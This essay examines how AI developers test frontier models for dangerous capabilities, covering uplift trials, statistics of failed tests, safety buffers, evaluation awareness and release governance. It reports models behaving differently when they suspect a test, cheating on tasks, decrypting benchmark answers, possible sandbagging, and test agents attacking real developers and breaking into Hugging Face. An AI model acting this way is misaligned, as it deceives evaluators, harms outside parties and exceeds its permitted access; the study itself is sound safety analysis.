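Some tests are far more expensive than others. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that long runs on cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500, which is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model. A controlled trial of laboratory skills can take more than 20,000 hours of participants' time, and developers may have released better models before the results appear.

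### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which appears to be the one whose early results Google DeepMind used. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They spent four hours a day in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools.

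The participants worked alone, without a teacher or written procedure, on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The models had no visible effect on the main outcome, which was completing all three tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Other measures favoured the group with models. In cell culture, 69 percent of that group succeeded, against 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis that the researchers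 added afterwards, which pooled all the tasks, a person with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent range around this estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. What it rules out therefore depends on how one reads a phrase like "significantly help" in Anthropic's threshold. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not increase novices' success tenfold, but it leaves open whether they doubled it.

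The laboratory also differed from an attacker's situation in ways that could bias the result either way. The organisers supplied equipment, materials and clear goals, which an attacker would have to manage without, but the trial could not measure any help a model might give with obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Many participants also used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells by eye is part of the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

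Computer-based trials have produced much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biological problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. In a more recent Anthropic trial, participants wrote virology protocols, some with the help of Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without a model to 0.68 for the best-equipped group, according to *Section 2*, a web page that reproduces figures from the company's report. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the older Opus 4.6.

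The most likely reason for the gap between the two kinds of trial is that models are good at planning experiments, but carrying them out is a separate skill that takes hands-on practice. However, the models in the laboratory trial were also older than Mythos Preview, and these results include no comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model, so the 2025 result may not hold for newer models.

### Why passing a test shows more than failing it

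A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability. It may have misunderstood the instructions, refused, run out of time, lacked a tool, failed by chance, or recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but that no principled method establishes an upper bound.

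OpenAI's tests of Astra show how strong a positive result can be. The model scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because the training data might have contained the answers, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, all made public between June and August 2026. Astra did well again and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. Leaked answers can't explain a working attack on a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level based on this evidence.

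Passing an easier test proves less. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 challenges it solved. Google DeepMind's experts read the records and counted both, because they judged that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcut. Test systems are also often easier targets than real ones. AISI's two simulated company networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, recommends adding defenders who respond to the attack.

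A rule-out test also assumes that the attack cannot succeed without the ability it tests for. If making a certain weapon requires troubleshooting a virus culture, and neither the model nor its user can do that, the attack fails there. But the experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an attacker could also combine two models, one good at ideas and one good at practical details, even if each would have failed the test alone.

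### How many failures it takes

Chance alone can make a capable model look harmless. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this probability equals 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

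If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A shortcut for this upper limit is 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, which gives 15 percent here. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. To rule out a success rate of 1 percent or more, testers need about 300 failures in a row.

A 1 percent success rate can still matter, because an attacker may be able to try many times. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A tester who makes only 20 attempts has an 82 percent chance of seeing no successes, and would then probably report that the model can't do the task.

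Being able to make many attempts matters most when each one takes little effort, a failure does not alert the target, and the attacker can tell when one has worked. Attacks on a copy of a program meet all three conditions, including the last, because the attacker can see whether the copy breaks. Biology is different because a novice can ask a model for 100 versions of a laboratory procedure but may be unable to tell which one is right, and trying each of them could take weeks.

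Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if a model succeeds once in up to 200 attempts. This rule is sensible, but how much a failed test can rule out depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails a challenge 10 times, its success rate could still be 26 percent, while after 200 failures the limit is 1.5 percent. The number of challenges also limits what the test can rule out. Even if Gemini 3 Pro could never have solved any of the 13 new challenges, it might still have been able to solve up to about 21 percent of similar ones, assuming the 13 were a random sample.

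At $10 a run, 300 attempts at a task cost $3,000, so money is rarely the obstacle in cyber testing. The formula treats the attempts as independent trials of the model's full ability, but in practice they all share the same prompt, tools and time limit. If the prompt is bad, 300 failures are weak evidence about what the model could do with a better one.

### What more computing reveals

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how much of a model's ability a tight limit on computing can hide. It estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. One recent model managed tasks of about 40 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours when it could use 50 million. For the most capable models of the time, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

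Longer tasks take more tokens, so a low token limit distorts results most on the hardest tasks, where the results matter most. When a model runs out of tokens, its failure looks like inability. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break through one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model did it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

Even 50 million tokens may be too few. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the AISI study behind some of these figures, tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each. All ten models' success rates were still rising at the 50-million limit. The researchers used only simple methods: a larger budget, automatic summaries so that the model could keep track of long work, and permission to submit another answer after a wrong one. A determined team with purpose-built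 tools might get further. Barnett and Thiergart recount a 2024 case in which better tools raised the share of one class of software flaw that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit from 5 percent to 71 percent.

More computing does not always improve a model's score. On a set of difficult medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained about a third of a point. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget per task raised scores on a set of attack problems but brought no meaningful improvement on a set of defensive ones, where the agent often kept searching after it had missed the crucial clue. Extra computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. In a rule-out test, testers can therefore raise the budget step by step and plot the scores. If the curve has flattened, more computing of the same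 kind is unlikely to change the result. If it is still rising, the highest score so far is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A result can also go out of date before a model is released. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, no model had completed the second of its simulated networks until the institute received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier result was correct for the version AISI had tested, but anyone relying on it would have been wrong about the newer one. Google DeepMind ran its full biological tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and made only limited checks on the final one. It had compared the two and found no material difference in ability. This approach is reasonable, but the result for the final version then depends on that comparison too.

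### When testers can do better than attackers

The problem of upper bounds looks less serious if the danger comes from people misusing a model. Testers then only have to get more out of the model than an attacker would, rather than discover everything it could ever do. A company's own testers can use a version that has had no safety training and never refuses, train it further on dangerous tasks, and tell it whether its answers are right. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on a very hard general exam, a larger budget added 15.5 percentage points with such feedback and 8.3 without it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing can work this way in principle, but doubt that the tests of 2024 were thorough enough.

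The argument that attackers will fail where testers failed is strongest for novices. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, so an amateur attacker would probably get less out of a model than a competent tester does. If a well-resourced team has tried hard with an unrestricted model and failed, a biology student with an ordinary account is unlikely to succeed.

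This argument becomes weaker once someone can download or steal the model's weights, because attackers can then remove its refusals and train it further. A state's intelligence service may be at least as skilled as the testers. Users also keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvements or giving test results an expiry date. The testers must also make real use of their advantages, since an unrestricted model tested on a budget of 2.5 million tokens may still look much weaker than it is. The argument does not apply to a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

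Anthropic's two biological thresholds differ in this respect. Testers have a clear advantage over the novices described in the threshold for known weapons, but much less of one over the well-funded team described in the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic treats its recent Mythos models as having reached the first threshold. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the second, higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. When MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision, it pointed out how heavily Anthropic had relied on tests that need a lot of human work.

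## What happens when models improve faster than the tests

A rule-out test is useful only while models fail it. Once a model passes, the test is saturated and can no longer show whether the model is above or below the threshold. Even a test that models still fail can come too late if a model goes from harmless to dangerous between two rounds of testing. A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently as a result.

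### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 passed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), which describes its abilities and the tests it went through, shows that many of the company's automated tests could no longer rule anything out.

At the time, a model would cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. Anthropic reasoned that a model that could not do small research tasks could not do the whole job, so it tested its models on a set of these tasks. Most had a pass mark based on an expert's work.

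| Task | Pass mark | Best result of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a piece of low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times with standard tools, 427 with experimental ones |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Write tools that help a weaker model play a text-based game | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Forecast a series of measurements, hardest version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
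| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90 percent of test cases | 98 percent of basic cases, 66 percent of complex ones |
| Complete scaled-down versions of real research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |

Opus 4.6 still failed the hardest forecasting task and the complex part of the compiler task, but Anthropic judged the tests saturated or close to it and planned to stop using most of them. The model also narrowly failed a test for a lower level of ability. It fixed about 21 of 45 faults in real software, each of which would take a person more than an hour, and the pass mark was half. Because a model can fail a test meant for a lower level and pass several meant for a higher one, any single test is an unreliable basis for ruling out a level of ability.

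In biology, Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to reach the lower pass mark on each of six computational tasks. It also scored 48 percent on a set of virology questions on which experts average 22 percent. Anthropic concluded that its automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the higher of its two biological thresholds, which then concerned help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources. In cybersecurity, the model solved nearly every challenge in Cybench, a public collection, when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic wrote that its current tests could no longer track progress. The company had no formal threshold for hacking, so these results triggered no predetermined response, but it did add safeguards against misuse.

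Anthropic correctly points out that a saturated test is not evidence of danger. The company built the tests so that it would be reassuring if a model failed them, so a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Once models passed, Anthropic needed other evidence, and most of what it had left was human judgement.

### Surveys and experts in place of tests

For AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more alarming answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final count as zero out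 of 16.

METR examined this survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February risk report. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so if all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, the result would still have been that nobody expected the model to reach the threshold. Staff also read in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether Anthropic could rule the threshold out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people it contacted, but METR saw only summaries of those conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

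METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original risk report alone. Developers don't have evidence from public use when they decide whether to release a model, though it can later confirm their decision.

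For biology, Anthropic turned to trials with experts. In one, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In another, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people face when carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory.

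The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose average was 6.6. But two months later Mythos Preview, with an average of 4.3 (see *Section 2*), would have set off the original alarm. Anthropic may be right that 4.5 was too cautious, since a single critical failure can ruin a protocol. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company moved an alarm to calibrate it better or because a model was about to reach it.

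Trials with people are also hard to compare with each other. Participants using Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than others had with the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four. A difference like that could hide a modest improvement between models.

Later models have made the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented this with its own tests over ten working days.

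Scores in the expert trials have not yet reached the maximum. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews most major releases, quotes the results of a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, released in November. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the second biological threshold, but he objects that Anthropic had not stated what result would have counted as crossing it. Without such a figure, each model can be a little better than the last without anyone ever concluding that the threshold has been crossed.

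### How early an alarm has to sound

An alarm can give enough warning only if it sounds well below the dangerous level. The necessary distance, or safety buffer, depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them, and how long safeguards take to build.

Suppose that a model's ability doubles every d months, that the developer tests every T months, and that safeguards take L months to put in place. In the worst case, the model is just below the alarm level at one test and passes it the next day. The developer finds out T months later, by which time ability has grown by a factor of 2^(T/d). While the developer builds safeguards, ability grows by a further factor of 2^(L/d). For the safeguards to be ready in time, the alarm level must therefore be below the dangerous level by a factor of

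2^(T/d) × 2^(L/d) = 2^((T+L)/d).

If tests run every six months, safeguards take three months to build, and ability doubles every four months, this factor is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. If ability doubles every two months instead, the factor is 2^(9/2), or about 23. The table lists the buffer for other cases, all with three months for safeguards.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
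|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 | 4.8 | 22.6 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Constant testing | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that ability grows steadily and that one number can describe it, whereas real models improve in jumps and unevenly across tasks. The formula still shows what happens when a developer misjudges the pace. Suppose the developer expects ability to double every four months and sets a buffer of 4.8, but ability doubles every two months. The model then crosses the whole buffer in four and a half months, so it can become dangerous six weeks before the next scheduled test.

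The three rates in the table are close to measured rates. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rated models by the length of the software tasks they could complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months from 2024 onward. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had since roughly doubled in speed, which would shorten the doubling time from four months to about two if the two measures are comparable.

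Companies made their promises about testing when progress was slower. Anthropic's 2023 policy set tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute. Anthropic later gave a ninefold gain in effective compute as an example of a year's progress. At that rate, if safeguards took another three months, the buffer had to cover six months of progress, or a threefold gain, so the company had a comfortable margin. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months, which raised the necessary buffer to 5.2-fold. If progress then doubled in speed, to 81-fold a year, the necessary buffer would be 27-fold. By 2026 Anthropic no longer had a numerical buffer.

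A developer can avoid part of the problem by testing after a fixed amount of growth instead of a fixed time. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute during training, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Such a rule brings tests earlier when progress is faster, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to prepare safeguards. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, it triples in three months, so three months of work on safeguards requires a threefold buffer. Combined with the growth allowed between tests, this means OpenAI's rule would need a sixfold buffer and Google DeepMind's an 18-fold one.

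Companies test more often than their longest intervals suggest, because they test each major model before releasing it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 between February and November 2026, two or three months apart. But testing tied to releases can miss models that a company uses only internally, and the dangers of automated AI research could arise from those models first.

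A large buffer can set off the alarm for harmless models. If the dangerous level were the ability to do 40-hour tasks, a buffer of 4.8 would put the alarm at about eight hours and a buffer of 23 at less than two. Many useful and harmless models can do two hours of an expert's work. The developer would have to prepare strong safeguards for all of them, and staff who hear an alarm with every release may stop taking it seriously. The developer could instead stop development when the alarm sounds, so that ability doesn't grow while it builds the safeguards. With tests every six months and ability doubling every two months, the buffer needed then falls from 23 to 8.

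### Models that recognise a test

A perfectly timed test can still mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test, but this misses any recognition the model does not write down.

Anthropic therefore also looked inside Opus 4.6. Its researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary situation, and recorded the numbers the model computed internally. Subtracting one record from the other gave a pattern associated with being tested. They then suppressed this pattern while the model worked, to see whether its behaviour changed. As a control, they suppressed patterns from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

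Suppressing one of the four patterns Anthropic tried moderately increased Opus 4.6's misconduct in automated audits, which put a model through large numbers of simulated situations. Mainly, the model cooperated more readily with people trying to misuse it. It still misbehaved less than the older Sonnet 4.5, and its misconduct stayed near zero in staged opportunities to commit blackmail or sabotage research. The model may be somewhat less safe in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises a malicious request, in which case it would recognise requests from real criminals in the same way. Anthropic could not tell which explanation was right. Suppression also left a good deal of the model's unspoken recognition of tests in place, at least in the blackmail scenario, so the full effect could be larger than the measured one.

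More recent models show more of this awareness. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined the transcript of each run, and a judge then scored how strongly the model treated the situation as a test. In 43 percent of transcripts the score was at least 6 out of 10, meaning awareness appeared to influence a specific choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits the company with publishing these rates but objects that it hardly estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might become more careful or more reckless, and the 43 percent could include both effects.

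*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether models cheat less when told that a task is part of a benchmark. The task offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, and some runs added one line stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, although it rarely cheated on most of the tasks designed to catch cheats. The work took a couple of days and the main comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the results hold up, a clean record on tests that look like tests is weaker evidence about the newest models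 than it was about older ones.

A model that knows its abilities are being tested could deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic has looked for this and found little sign of it. Suppressing the awareness patterns in Opus 4.6 did not significantly change its scores on two sets of biology questions. The company also had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, with researchers checking the suspicious ones, and found no explicit sandbagging. On eight of about 200 tasks, a later version of Opus 4.6 did markedly worse than an earlier one. Anthropic could explain six of these drops, mostly by refusals or quirks of the test, and thought the other two were probably harmless variation. It conceded that such a search could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions.

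Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. So far, the evidence that awareness distorts results is stronger for tests of conduct than for tests of dangerous ability. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone relying on a capability threshold, but less so once a model has crossed one, because the case for releasing it then depends partly on how it behaves.

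### The July test of Claude Mythos 5

On 28 July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some models it had set a capture-the-flag challenge in a simulated network had gone beyond the simulation. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did for cyber tests, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes AISI's finding that a model had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

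Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 percent. That leaves one such run among the 79 by other models, or about 1 percent. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

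The model may have thought everything it encountered was part of the exercise. AISI examined this explanation in October by replaying the scenario, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. These results count against the explanation but don't rule it out, because a model that suspects it is being tested may also disbelieve what it is told about the target.

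AISI also ran the replay on newer Claude models. They attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both consider Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in the study, but disagree on whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

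The replay alone can't show whether attacks are rare because newer models are better trained or because they recognise the test, since a model that recognises it will behave well in either case. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would help a little, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Suppressing this awareness inside the newer models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, would be a more direct check. If attacks stayed rare, better training would be the more likely reason. The July test was unusually informative because its consequences were real, and nobody can responsibly repeat it in that form.

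Four earlier incidents show that a model can also be more dangerous when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cyber tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. After these disclosures and AISI's, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

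### What the remedies cost

Testers can respond to saturation with harder tests. After its trial of Mythos 5, METR wrote that it would need to develop harder tasks to establish an upper limit by testing alone. Harder tasks take longer to write, need better experts to set the standard, and cost more each time a model attempts them. If ability doubles every two months, a test ten times harder than necessary lasts less than seven months. Expert trials stay useful for longer, but they take specialists days of work for each model, and a company releasing a model every two or three months may not wait for them.

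Because its staff were short of time, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find and fix faults in the software used to test it. The company did not think this posed a significant risk with that model, but warned that staff might accept changes to the tests that they did not fully understand. A model with hidden aims could then influence the measurement of its own abilities.

Forecasting a model's abilities takes less work than building harder tests. METR relied on a forecast when it could not find the limits of Mythos 5 with its tasks. It found that the results were consistent with the existing trend, and that a model on that trend probably could not automate long research projects. METR has also suggested that Anthropic track its research spending and the efficiency of its training methods, since these may give earlier warning than testing a finished model. But forecasts are least reliable when the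 trend changes, which is what a threshold for automated AI research is supposed to catch. Anthropic also holds most of the data needed to make them.

Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting of a test. Through monitoring, Anthropic discovered criminals using its models for extortion and what it considered a state-sponsored espionage campaign, but in both cases the attackers had already begun. Monitoring also requires a person or a model to read users' conversations, which makes them less private, and it is impossible when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

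Even a company's search of its own records can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three of the four incidents with the misconfigured simulation. It had overlooked a set of transcripts and didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed them and found nothing else as serious. AISI scanned around 40,000 of its own past transcripts and is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, which could stop such an action while it is happening.

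The remaining option is to treat a threshold as crossed until the developer can show that it has not been. OpenAI did this with Astra while it was still deciding whether Astra had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.6 and the threshold for AI research. It judged that the model was below the threshold but could not show this clearly, so it prepared the report on sabotage risks that crossing the threshold would have required. This approach removes the developer's incentive to run weak tests.

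The burden of presuming that a model has crossed a threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. For Opus 4.6 the burden was small, because the threshold required only a report and a level of security that Anthropic already had in place. Blocking suspicious cyber requests is more disruptive, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would get in the way of legitimate researchers and some defenders. If the threshold called for a halt to development, a company that presumed its model had crossed it could lose months of work over a danger that might not exist.

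## How a company decides that a line has been crossed, and what it then does

When a test result is alarming, people still have to decide what it means and how much to give up because of it. At the leading companies, the chief executive usually makes the final decision and is also accountable for the next release.

### Who decides

OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure of the three. Under the Preparedness Framework that applied to Astra, staff first run automated tests with preset alarm levels. A committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or call for better evidence, such as a study by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the committee reads a second report, on the safeguards, and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

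The chief executive, or someone they name, then decides. OpenAI states that leadership can act without the committee and that the committee has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the committee's members, for one year at a time. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the committee's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, which the board may reverse. Changes to the framework go through the same procedure, so the person who applies a threshold can also approve a new one.

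This arrangement has advantages, since a committee with a veto could delay an emergency pause as easily as a release, and one named decision-maker is easier to hold responsible than a group. But a chief executive who stops a release loses revenue immediately, while most of the harm from a wrong release would fall on other people. A board can correct for this only if it hears about the problem in time. A rule in OpenAI's separate document for regulators may help, because it requires the company to record why it accepts the remaining risk and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. A board member could later check whether any of those conditions had occurred.

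At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need their consent. Anthropic's current policy requires the consent of both bodies when a comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision. It is unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind can stop a release against the executives' wishes. None of the three frameworks gives anyone outside the company's governing bodies a veto.

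### Two rules of proof

Whoever decides whether a model has crossed a line needs a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear. A company can act once it has shown that a model has a dangerous ability, or as soon as it can no longer rule that ability out. The first rule misses more dangerous models, and the second causes more false alarms.

Which rule is better depends on what the errors cost. Suppose safeguards cost C whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, and suppose they would prevent an expected harm of H if it is. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worth their cost when

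p × H > C, or p > C/H.

Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million, and a dangerous model without them would have a 5 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. H, the expected damage if the model is dangerous, is then $10 billion, so the company should act if it sees more than a 1 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Waiting for proof would be reckless. But if the only available response is a long halt that costs $5 billion, the company should halt only if it puts that chance above 50 percent. The more expensive the precaution, the stronger the evidence the company needs to justify it.

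The calculation changes if the company counts only its own losses. If $200 million of the $10 billion would fall on the company and the rest on everybody else, it would not spend $100 million until the probability passed 50 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate p or H with much confidence. The gap between the two thresholds is still the main argument for fixing the rule of proof before a particular release is at stake.

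OpenAI reports that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence", but this statement does not commit it to doing so in future. Its Preparedness Framework bases the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold on an overall judgement of the evidence, although it tells staff to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross one.

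The way testers score answers can also imply a rule of proof. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, 60 questions cover practical knowledge that people normally pick up in a laboratory, and the alarm level is 80 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra's score as 63 percent. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. When testers counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. OpenAI used the higher figure and treated Astra as High in biology, while noting that laboratory trials might later change that conclusion.

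Precaution also inconveniences users by blocking some harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards blocked 4.7 percent of harmless biology requests, up from 1 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blocked 83 percent of the requests that SecureBio wanted blocked, up from 66 percent.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI missed an alarm in the summer of 2026. AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were trying to complete tests of their hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI's investigators found signs that training had accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind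 the break-in.

The activity leading up to the attack began in May, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and only then learned of its part in the attack.

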